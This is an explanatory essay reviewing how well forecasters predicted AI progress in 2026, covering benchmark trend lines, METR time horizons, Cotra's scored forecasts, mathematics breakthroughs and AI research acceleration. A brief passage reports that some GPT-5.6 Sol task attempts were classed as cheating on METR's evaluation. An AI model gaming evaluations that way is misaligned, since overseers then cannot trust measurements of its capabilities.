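Substituting the first equation into the second again gives an S-shaped curve over time. Arena ratings provide more data, because nearly every major model has one, while few had been tested on the harder benchmarks. One drawback is that people vote for answers they like, so a model's rating can rise without the model getting better at repairing code.

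To check the method, they took 38 older models with scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted the curves to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The typical errors for frontier models, in percentage points, were:

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from release date | Starting from computing power |
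|---|---|---|
| Directly | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through the Arena rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through a summary of scores on other benchmarks | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The method that did best needed scores that many frontier models lacked, so Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Arena ratings instead. In the backtests, they tested some predictions over only two months, which gave little reason to trust the paper's forecast for a year ahead.

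They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, which is how hard people work to draw out a model's ability. Their simple agent, which had a command line, Python and a file editor, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the best public agent using the same model solved 62.2%. The table compares their forecasts for January 2026 with the survey's median forecasts and the best results at the end of 2025.

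| Benchmark | Trend, low elicitation | Trend, high elicitation | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecasts were closer to the actual scores than the survey was, by one point on SWE-bench Verified and four on Cybench. This is weak evidence that trend lines predict better than people do, since both sets of predictions were too high on SWE-bench Verified and far too low on Cybench.

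On Cybench, the models were about half a year ahead of the forecast, which had the score rising from 66% in January 2026 to 90% in December. If the log odds rose steadily between those dates, the score would reach 82%, the level the models had already reached, around July. On RE-Bench, the paper forecast a score of 1, equal to a human expert's, around December 2026, and a model passed it about a year sooner. The paper's 95% range for that date included late 2025, but it ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which was wide enough that the result was likely to fall inside it.

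The low-elicitation figures should be judged less harshly because they describe a simple agent, while the results come from whichever setup worked best. This also explains part of the RE-Bench error, because METR, which supplied those scores, had not put much effort into elicitation.

The paper had warned that its forecasts might be too low because nearly all its data came from models built before reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Two of the three errors fit that warning, since those forecasts were too low. The third, for SWE-bench Verified, may have occurred because the forecast curve could rise to 100%. Even a year later, all the models Epoch AI had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems.

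### Estimating a capability index

Capability indexes such as Epoch AI's, which combine many benchmarks into one number, use a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. In a common version, the expected score of model i on benchmark j is

1 / (1 + e^−αⱼ(Cᵢ − Dⱼ))

Cᵢ is the model's ability, Dⱼ is the benchmark's difficulty, and αⱼ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. A forecaster can then fit a line such as

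ln H = u + vC

to models whose time horizon H is already known, and use it to predict the horizon of a model that METR hasn't tested.

An overall score can hide differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores on Epoch AI's index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. If the two models rank the same way on METR's tasks as on the other software tests, anyone predicting software horizons from the overall index would put them in the wrong order.

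The index's trend has also changed speed at least once. Epoch AI found an acceleration around April 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a second acceleration for Anthropic's models, whose pace on the index has roughly doubled since October 2025. A straight line fitted before then would have predicted only about half of the later gain. The evidence for this second change is harder to check because it comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

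The regression is least reliable beyond the longest horizon anyone has measured. Naam found that METR-based estimates made with this kind of conversion were far longer than OpenAI's and Google's internal figures.

### Predicting Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex

Anthropic and OpenAI released these models on 5 February 2026, and METR published the models' horizons on 20 February. Between those dates, one forecaster tried to predict METR's results.

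The forecaster extended Epoch AI's index with newer benchmarks and used ten benchmarks that involved agents or difficult reasoning. The forecaster then fitted a line to predict time horizon from ability, using the eight models released since o3 in 2025 that METR had measured. The strongest model was given twice the weight of the weakest. The line matched GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 very well, but both were among the eight models used to fit it, so the match didn't test its predictions.

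The new models had few published scores, mostly on different tests. GPT-5.3-Codex had scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-bench Pro and Cybench. Opus 4.6 had scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, ARC-AGI-2, GDPval-AA and a version of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.3-Codex led by 65% to 63% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the only test they shared. But Opus 4.6 had done extremely well on ARC-AGI-2, which the index rated as the hardest of the ten, so the trend line predicted a far longer horizon for it.

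The forecaster didn't believe the trend line's prediction and made a more cautious one. Developers choose which scores to publish, and Anthropic had published a score for ARC-AGI-2 but not for SWE-bench Pro. The forecaster's Twitter followers had also voted.

| | Followers | Forecaster | METR, 20 February | METR, after the 3 March correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9 hours | 8.7 hours | 14.5 hours | 12.0 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) |
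| GPT-5.3-Codex | 8.7 hours | 8.25 hours | 6.5 hours | between 5.2 and 6.5 hours |

The first published values are in *AGI Progress Journal* (2026). The last entry is a bound, based on METR's statement that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR's intervals often run from half the estimate to twice the estimate, which for GPT-5.3-Codex would be roughly 3 to 13 hours. Every forecast in the table is compatible with METR's measurements.

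On the first published values, the forecaster was off by a typical factor of 1.45 and the followers by 1.57. Giving both models the same horizon, anywhere from 6.5 to 14.5 hours, would have produced a typical error of 1.49, because moving closer to one result on a logarithmic scale means moving equally far from the other. A forecast could do better only by putting the right model ahead. The followers had the order wrong, while the forecaster correctly put Opus 4.6 ahead, but only by half an hour. The original line had correctly put it well ahead.

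OpenAI described GPT‑5.3‑Codex as "the most capable agentic coding model to date" in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026). METR's first estimate put the model 1% below GPT-5.2.

#### One more model changes the answer

Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, including an exceptional one on ARC-AGI-2. Adding these scores lowered the index's difficulty rating for ARC-AGI-2 and raised it for SWE-bench Pro. Opus 4.6 therefore got less credit for its ARC-AGI-2 score and GPT-5.3-Codex got more for its SWE-bench Pro score, which moved GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead even though neither model had changed. The forecaster added this update on 20 February, the same day METR's results came out and showed Opus 4.6 ahead.

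More data made the forecast worse here, partly through bad luck. The two models shared only one benchmark, so comparing them depended on estimates of how hard the other tests were, and a single strong new model could change those estimates.

Selective reporting leaves forecasters with too few scores, and those scores tend to be too high. Suppose ten benchmarks each measure a model's ability with an independent random error of the same size. Three chosen at random would give a fair estimate on average, but the best three would give one that is too high by about 1.07 standard deviations. If one standard deviation corresponds to a 30% longer horizon, the forecast will be about 32% too long. The forecaster trusted Google's numbers somewhat more because they included at least one weak score. Even so, the revised line predicted an 11-hour horizon for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose predecessor had been 18.5%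 below the line.

Correcting for this bias was sensible, but it helped only with GPT-5.3-Codex, which did worse than its published scores suggested. Opus 4.6 did better than the forecaster's reduced figure.

#### How wrong was the Opus 4.6 forecast?

That depends on how METR's data are analyzed. In its March note, METR tried several other reasonable methods on the same results.

| Analysis | Opus 4.6 horizon | Followers' 7.9 hours | Forecaster's 8.7 hours |
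|---|---|---|---|
| First published | 14h 30m | 46% too low | 40% too low |
| Corrected | 11h 59m | 34% too low | 27% too low |
| Same steepness for every model's curve | about 8h 20m | 5% too low | 4% too high |
| Corrected, then adjusted for errors in human task times | 7h 38m | 3% too high | 14% too high |
| Corrected, private tasks only | 7h 11m | 10% too high | 21% too high |

The third row deserves some weight because METR tested how well each method predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, and using one steepness for all models did best. Both forecasts were nearly perfect by that method. METR still uses its usual curve for the official figure, so anyone forecasting "METR's horizon" is partly forecasting METR's choice of statistical method.

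### Doubling every seven months or every four?

METR's long-run doubling time for time horizons was about seven months, but since 2024 it has been closer to four. Comparing the two rates from GPT-5 onward requires a starting value from the same task suite as the later results. Adding 55% to GPT-5's original time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes gives about 3 hours 32 minutes on the enlarged suite.

| Model | Released | Starting value | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's estimate |
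|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2h 17m | 3.2 hours | 4.1 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2h 17m | 3.3 hours | 4.2 hours | 4.8 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 3h 32m | 5.3 hours | 7.3 hours | about 5.9 hours |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 3h 32m | 6.4 hours | 10 hours | 5.2 to 6.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3h 32m | 6.4 hours | 10 hours | 12 hours |
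| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 3h 32m | 10 hours | 22 hours | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 3h 32m | 13 hours | 33 hours | about a work week |

The GPT-5.2 figure comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from Faisal, who also gives METR's latest doubling time as 3.6 months. METR measured Astra on its third suite, so the last row is only a rough comparison. GPT-5's 55% gain predates the March correction, and a lower starting value would put the later models further above both lines.

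Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra were all above the four-month line. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex were closer to the seven-month line or below it. The four-month trend has been good at predicting how the best model available at a given time performs, but poor at predicting how the next model released will perform.

Greenblatt's prediction of a 170-day doubling time also looks more accurate when the starting value comes from the right suite. It then implies 7.4 hours for Opus 4.6, which is within METR's interval, instead of the 4.8 hours implied by GPT-5's old value.

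One model's result isn't enough to tell which rate is right. Opus 4.6's interval is consistent with any doubling time from about six weeks to ten months. METR's middle figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is 71 hours, which it calculated by discarding the attempts it classed as cheating. R&D World gives the interval for that figure as 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of its three figures for Sol robust.

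"On trend" is therefore a weaker claim than it sounds. METR used the phrase for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose range of 75 to 350 minutes was wide enough to include both trend lines in the table and the possibility of no progress. In June, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5 "roughly on-trend" after testing it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but these were too easy to set an upper limit on what the model could do.

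Some people have predicted that the rate of growth would change. On the day METR published its 14.5-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, *AGI Progress Journal* concluded that an accelerating exponential now fitted the data best. Less than two weeks later, METR cut the estimate by 17%. Another analyst wrote in early 2026 that growth had reached about 10-fold a year and would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still 10-fold growth a year, so no slowdown had appeared by November. Metavert extended the existing trend, predicting week-long tasks by late 2026 and month-long tasks by mid-2027. The first of these predictions came true with GPT-6 Astra.

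In early May 2026, superforecasters expected the longest 80% horizon to reach three to four hours by the end of the year, according to gentic.news. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to 3.4 hours by December, and doubling every four months to 7.6 hours. The superforecasters' forecast matches the seven-month rate, though they may have reasoned quite differently. Claude Mythos Preview reached that range within weeks.

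### Does adjusting the trend help?

A few forecasters recorded both what their trend or model implied and what they finally predicted.

| Forecast | Trend or model alone | After adjustment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt: MATH score, June 2023 | 85% | 73% | 69.6% |
| Greenblatt: GPT-5's horizon | 3 hours | 2.75 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Cotra: longest horizon at the end of 2026 | somewhat under 20 hours | 24 hours | about a work week by November |
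| The February forecaster: Opus 4.6's horizon | far above the followers' 7.9 hours | 8.7 hours | 12 hours |

In the first three cases, the forecasters adjusted the trend line's prediction in the right direction but not far enough. Steinhardt, Greenblatt and Cotra each had a specific reason to think the line was off. Cotra raised the forecast because the recent doubling time might be shorter than the long-run one.

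The February forecaster also had a good, specific reason for adjusting the trend line's prediction, but the adjustment removed the one thing the line had right, the size of Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.3-Codex. Four cases can't show how often adjustments help, especially since forecasters who write down both the trend line's prediction and their adjusted one are probably more careful than most.

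## Did forecasters foresee the models of 2026?

Forecasters were roughly right about the overall pace of progress in 2026, a little low on several measures, and badly wrong about mathematics. Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon was one of 19 she published on 14 January. The others covered a capability index, revenue, opinion polls, ten practical tasks and four extreme events. All 19 run until 31 December, so any grade given in early December is provisional.

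### Cotra's numbers

Cotra gave medians for five quantities on Planned Obsolescence, most with a range.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Value in January | Median | 20th to 80th percentile | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon | 4h 49m | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | about a work week |
| Best score on Epoch AI's capability index | 154 | 169 | none given | 166 in September |
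| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion | about $65 billion for Anthropic alone in September |
| Americans who name technology as the top problem | 1% | 2% | 1% to 7% | open |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists, in percentage points | +4.4 | +4 | −10 to +8 | open |

The index forecast was a plain trend extrapolation. The best score had been rising by 15.5 points a year, a pace that would take it from 154 to 169 by the end of December. When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, the trend predicted a best score of about 164, and Lee gives the model 166. If the best score kept rising from there at the old pace, it would reach 171 by the end of the year. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the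 top two places. The median forecast of 169 therefore looks close, and perhaps slightly low.

Cotra's revenue forecast is inconsistent. She called her median of $110 billion "a ~5x increase", but it is only 3.6 times the $30.5 billion baseline, and a fivefold increase would be about $150 billion. If the December figure is near $150 billion, her median will have been too low but her growth rate almost exactly right. By September, Anthropic's revenue alone had passed her 20th percentile for all three companies combined.

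### Too low in January, too high in March

By 5 March, Cotra thought her year-end forecast of 24 hours was much too conservative. METR had already put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. She now guessed that the best models would pass 100 hours on tasks like METR's by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

Her post on Planned Obsolescence (2026) relied less on the 12-hour figure, which she didn't take literally, than on what Opus 4.6 had done with METR's longest tasks. Of the 19 software tasks in the suite that would take a person more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Agents elsewhere had built a browser and a compiler from very exact specifications, work that would take a person weeks or months.

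Cotra also had a theoretical reason to expect a surge. Several people can't usefully share debugging one failing test, but they can share a month's work on an online shop, with one building the checkout and another the inventory page. Most year-long software projects may similarly consist of jobs that take a week or two. If so, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could complete projects of almost any size, with some copies managing others, and its measured time horizon would rise sharply. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

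METR's measurements don't show such a surge yet. The latest doubling time Faisal reports is 3.6 months, only slightly shorter than the earlier four months. If GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a work week means 40 hours, the model is almost exactly at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast, which makes that forecast low but respectable. Her March guess of 100 hours was further off, because it was too high by a factor of 2.5, while her January figure of 24 hours was too low by a factor of 1.7.

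Her March forecast may still prove right, but little time is left. On the 3.6-month trend, even a model released on New Year's Eve would reach only about 85 hours, and METR typically needs at least one or two weeks to test a model. The only published estimate above 100 hours is for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it counts cheating as success.

All of this depends on a new task suite for which most human completion times are estimates. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised METR's time horizons by 28% to 47%. A similar correction would put Astra at 51 to 59 hours, clearly above Cotra's January range but well below 100 hours.

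### Ten tasks

Cotra also listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones at about 20%. She scored all ten on 13 August in a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026). (The post describes a prediction as "falsified" once an AI has done the task, even where she had expected it to.)

| Task | Probability | Cotra's verdict in August |
|---|---|---|
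| Play Pokémon or a similar video game as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
| Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear |
| Make a coherent four-minute video from a one-paragraph prompt | 80% | Close |
| Make a two-hour visual novel (a simple choose-your-own-adventure game) as good as the worst that people buy | 80% | Probably done |
| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done |
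| Win at the card game Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player | 20% | Not done |
| Organize a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Far from done |
| Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | 20% | Not done |
| Make an adventure game as good as two that she admires | 20% | Not done |
| Write, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue could publish | 20% | Ambiguous, but beaten "in spirit" |

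The clearest successes came in the summer. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps over months. In June, Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which Cotra thinks is close to a ten-year-old's time. At the Olympiad in July, several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42. In 2025, the models had won gold but all failed the hardest problem.

The models did much worse at Slay the Spire 2. In one project, agents with software built specially for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher. Cotra's August wording compares the models with a top player who has had 50 hours of practice. The January wording didn't limit practice, so the August standard is easier to meet, but the agents still fell well short of it.

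Cotra used two of the models, Fable and Sol, to help with the grading, and Fable graded more generously. Fable rated it likely that an AI had organized a birthday party somewhere without anyone documenting it, Sol rated it unlikely, and Cotra leaned toward Sol's rating. She was more confident that no AI had organized a wedding, because companies have a strong incentive to offer the service and she would have heard about the first one.

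Cotra concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% sooner than she had predicted. A rough check gives a similar answer, but only if some of the predictions are judged generously. Her probabilities implied five successes by the end of the year. By 13 August, 60% of the time between forecast and deadline had passed, so a steady pace would have produced three. There were four, a third more than expected, if both the visual novel and the mathematics paper count. Without the paper, there were three, as expected. Cotra adds that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tends to favor AI.

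If the year had ended with only the Pokémon and Olympiad successes, her Brier score for the ten tasks would have been 0.22. Adding the visual novel and the paper leaves it at 0.22, because the visual novel improves the score as much as the paper worsens it. If AI also completes the party and the short video by 31 December, the score improves to 0.10. Her score can therefore improve even when milestones come sooner than she expected.

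By December, AI agents could indisputably do the mathematical half of the paper task. Several people had told Cotra in August that the agents couldn't yet explain their research well enough to write the paper alone, and she said their poor writing might leave it unclear all year whether they could complete the task. The party task has also become more plausible. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with demonstrations of it running errands such as apartment hunting and finding a pediatrician, though these take far less coordination than planning a party with 20 guests, a cake and a budget. The other unfinished tasks remain open until the deadline.

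### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, two months after Opus 4.6. The model's hacking ability drew the most attention, and FutureSearch (2026) notes that *AI 2027* had described such skill emerging as a side effect of training in coding. Its general ability also surprised people who followed trends closely. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, says its writer had speculated about the pace of AI shortly before and "completely failed to anticipate this".

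Several people tried to predict Claude Mythos's time horizon before METR published one. On the day the model was announced, Donahue (2026) estimated it at 16 hours in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, by fitting a line relating models' combined benchmark scores to their METR horizons.

Forecasting AI Futures started from Anthropic's internal version of the capability index, on which Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher than Opus 4.6. Anthropic had calculated that progress since Opus 4.6 was 4.28 times as fast as before, so two months were worth about 8.6 months of ordinary progress. At one doubling every three months, that is 2.86 doublings:

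12 hours × 2^2.86 = 87 hours.

This estimate depends heavily on how the jump is measured. The writer read the scores off a graph. At the old pace of 15.7 points a year, eight points take only about six months, and the same method then gives 49 hours instead of 87.

| Prediction | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Donahue | about 16 hours |
| Opus 4.6's 12 hours, doubling every four months | 17 hours |
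| Forecasting AI Futures' method, with six months of progress | 49 hours |
| A reader's calculation on LessWrong (5.7 times Opus 4.6) | 68 hours |
| Forecasting AI Futures | 87 hours |
| **METR, 8 May** | **at least 16 hours** |

METR's figure is compatible with every estimate in the table. The suite had too few hard tasks to set a useful upper limit, so Mythos Preview could have been exactly on trend or years ahead of it. Astra's later result is indirect evidence against the two highest estimates, 68 and 87 hours. If Mythos Preview had reached either in April, Astra, OpenAI's best model in September, would have been far behind it, though METR tested the two models on different suites.

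The calculation on LessWrong appeared in a discussion of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. One participant had prepared a similar conversion from SWE-bench Verified scores but never published it, because they believed the benchmark's real ceiling was well below 100% and hadn't been sure a score of 93.9% was possible. The ceiling was evidently higher than the 87% that all of Epoch AI's tested models had reached together.

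METR could measure Mythos Preview's 80% horizon much better, and estimated it at 3 hours 6 minutes, up from about 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6 on the same suite. That is 2.7-fold growth between the two releases, whereas the four-month doubling trend predicts about 1.4-fold, so Mythos Preview was well above the trend by this stricter measure.

Users of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, had been betting on the ratio between the two horizons. The ratio was between 3 and 5 for most models of 2024 but nearly 12 for Opus 4.6, and users wondered whether models' ability to do long tasks was growing faster than their reliability. For Mythos Preview the ratio was at least 5. It would be about 5 with Donahue's figure of 16 hours and 28 with Forecasting AI Futures' figure of 87 hours, so METR's results couldn't settle that question either.

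### Did superforecasters see it coming?

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. That spring, the institute asked about the 80% horizon, and it published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 (median) | Year when the 80% horizon reaches eight hours (median) |
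|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the year's most surprising model, on 7 April, before the survey opened on 20 April. METR published the model's result on 8 May and the survey closed on 11 May, so a few respondents may have seen the result before answering. The Forecasting Research Institute published the answers on 2 June. People often describe the forecasts as made in early May and overtaken within weeks, but respondents already knew, or could have known, that the model had been announced.

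The superforecasters' median forecast matches the record doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours, where it stood when the survey opened. Mythos Preview alone brought the record to within half an hour of that forecast with almost eight months left in the forecast period, so the forecast was almost certainly too low.

Their answers to the second question were even more conservative. Horizons would have to double about every 15 months to go from 3.5 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in mid-2028. The experts' two medians imply a doubling only about every 34 months. Medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent, but these two would be consistent only if progress slowed sharply almost immediately.

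METR-style estimates of the time horizon for this autumn's models may already be near eight hours. OpenAI measured an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes on its own staff's work. Naam compared this with a METR-based estimate of roughly nine hours, 33 times as long. The panel had forecast results on METR's benchmark, not on office work, so the nine-hour estimate is the relevant one. If it is right, the superforecasters' milestone arrived more than a year early.

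### What people expected of the next models

After Mythos Preview, forecasters also asked whether later models would keep improving at the same speed. Forecasting AI Futures considered what would happen if horizons doubled every month from then on. At that rate, they would have grown from 87 hours in April to about 350 hours when Claude Fable 5 came out in June. They would have reached 2,600 hours, more than a year of full-time work, when GPT-6 Astra came out in September, but Astra's actual horizon was about 40 hours.

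The writer had called this scenario unlikely and thought the jump was probably an outlier. Claude Opus 4.7 seemed to confirm that when it fell on the old trend nine days later. But METR found in November that Anthropic's progress had run at about twice its earlier pace since October 2025. Anthropic's April analysis had estimated the speedup at 1.86-fold when measured from Opus 4.5 and 4.28-fold when measured from Opus 4.6. METR's figure is close to the first estimate, which covered a longer period, and well below the second, which depended almost entirely on a single model.

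Altman's Tokyo remark about "discovering new science" applied to both GPT-5 and GPT-6. It was fair for GPT-6, at least in mathematics, where OpenAI credits Astra with helping to solve long-standing open problems.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further than Altman at the launch and declared that artificial general intelligence had arrived, according to Latent.Space. LEAP's definition requires such a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically important tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert on LEAP's panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree such a system exists before 2100, and expected it in 2050 if it happened at all. Epoch AI has since tried six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and Hong reports that none met the standard for an employee. A system that falls short in even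 one occupation doesn't meet LEAP's definition, so Brockman must have meant something less demanding.

### Mathematics

In August, before the most famous results of the year, Cotra judged that progress in mathematics was well ahead of her predictions, while most other areas were on track or slightly ahead.

In January, she expected the best models to reach 169 on the capability index, and calculated that a model at that level would score about 85% on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath. She lowered this to 80% because progress usually slows near a benchmark's maximum. Astra's overall index was only 166, but it scored 98% on Tier 4, which is harder than all three. Lee puts its index for mathematics alone at 170. The index forecast was nearly right on average but far too low for mathematics, a difference that an average can't show.

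Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famously hard mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize (*Wave 2*, 2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040.

OpenAI released its proof of the Navier-Stokes problem a year after that survey. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Both are on the list.

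As a yes/no forecast, 60% has a decent Brier score of 0.16. It looks much worse as a forecast of timing. If these experts thought the chance was the same every year, 60% by the end of 2040 implies about 6% a year, or odds of roughly 16 to 1 against a solution within the first year. They may have thought a solution was more likely in later years, which would make those odds longer. The question also covered substantial assistance, so the Riemann proof counts despite Marcus's objection that a gifted mathematician guided it.

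The panel may not have been the ideal group to ask, because its experts were computer scientists, economists, people in industry and staff of policy research organizations, with no separate group of mathematicians. But in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts had already made the same kind of mistake about Olympiad gold.

In August 2026 Cotra counted more than a dozen open questions for which AI had found a computer-checked proof or counterexample. Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that by early November a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a quantum conjecture from 2008 by its third day. A forecaster in August who knew the Olympiad results would have had much better reasons to expect the autumn's proofs than anyone did in January.

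One reason for the surprise is that companies can train models especially well where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America attributes the gains in both mathematics and coding to reinforcement learning, which it describes as harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A finished proof is easy to check, even if the problem took mathematicians decades to solve. Forecasters who treated difficulty as the main obstacle therefore gave too little weight to how easily an answer can be checked.

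### Will AI research be next?

AI's progress in mathematics led Dwarkesh Patel to expect faster progress in other fields too. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

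Others had changed their forecasts before the autumn. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that during 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their predicted dates for AGI later, and that in 2026 they moved them earlier.

Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. The disagreement is partly about how much of AI research resembles mathematics. A researcher can quickly check whether new code runs faster, but may need months to learn whether a new research direction was worth pursuing.

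METR's November tests cover some of that second kind of work, and the results partly support both sides. Models designed evaluations that METR's staff couldn't use, and they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But Faisal also reports that a year earlier METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, so Claude Opus 5.5's borderline rating this time was progress. The suite that Kinniment and colleagues introduced has few such tasks, so nobody can yet fit a reliable trend to them.

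Cotra forecast a 10% chance that AI research would be automated. Her test is whether the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress. No company will try this, so somebody will have to judge from other evidence whether the test has been met.

The best available evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what that would require of the company's researchers:

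1. Overall progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If only the methods have sped up, they must be improving about two to three times as fast as before.
2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of the work done, so researchers must be working four to nine times as fast.
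3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about twelvefold. The match is encouraging, although people are poor judges of their own productivity.

In April, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speedup from Mythos Preview, and the company estimated that doubling the overall rate of progress would take a speedup roughly ten times as large, or about fortyfold. Greenblatt thought a fourfold speedup was already enough to make progress 1.75 times as fast. If the rate of progress grows as a fixed power of the researchers' speedup, the predicted rate at a twelvefold speedup is 1.6 times normal by Anthropic's estimate and 2.7 times by Greenblatt's. METR's central figure of 2 falls between these predictions, and its range of 1.3 to 3 includes both. Lifland's estimate of 1.7 for AI's contribution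 alone is closer to Anthropic's.

None of this shows that Anthropic could manage without its researchers. A tool that makes people ten times as productive may still be useless without them, and Cotra's threshold concerns what happens when they leave. Her other three extreme forecasts for 2026 were 5% for AI that outperforms the best human expert in every domain, 2.5% for AI that could sustain itself if all humans died, and 0.5% for an unrecoverable loss of control. If none of the four happens by 31 December, her average Brier score on them will be 0.003, only slightly worse than the 0 that someone would get by giving each a 0% chance.

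## Were dangerous capabilities foreseen?

Models passed tests of dangerous knowledge and skill sooner than forecasters expected. But in the largest experiment on whether models help beginners in a biology laboratory, forecasters overestimated the benefit. Few of their forecasts of actual harm can be scored yet.

A warning about a model can predict a test score, how much the model will help someone attempting harm, or the harm itself. These don't always occur together. A model can do very well on a virology exam and still be little use to a beginner in a lab, and someone who gets real help may still fail or be caught.

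### OpenAI's warning about GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI was worried about malicious uses, so it withheld the full model and released a much smaller one. Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) described a largely negative reaction from academics who study language processing. Some said the model was nothing special and OpenAI was only after publicity.

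OpenAI then published larger versions in stages. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8% of the full size, and the next was roughly a quarter. In August OpenAI released a version about half the full size. It planned to publish the full model a few months later, unless misuse of the half-size version or findings from OpenAI's research partners led it to reconsider.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using it for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no sign that anyone had done so.

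The warning can't really be scored, though it looks like a false alarm. OpenAI didn't say how much harm it expected or by when, and the November report came before the public had used the full model. If holding the model back prevented misuse, the warning would look wrong because OpenAI had acted on it. OpenAI also acknowledged that it couldn't see every threat and that determined groups could build their own copies.

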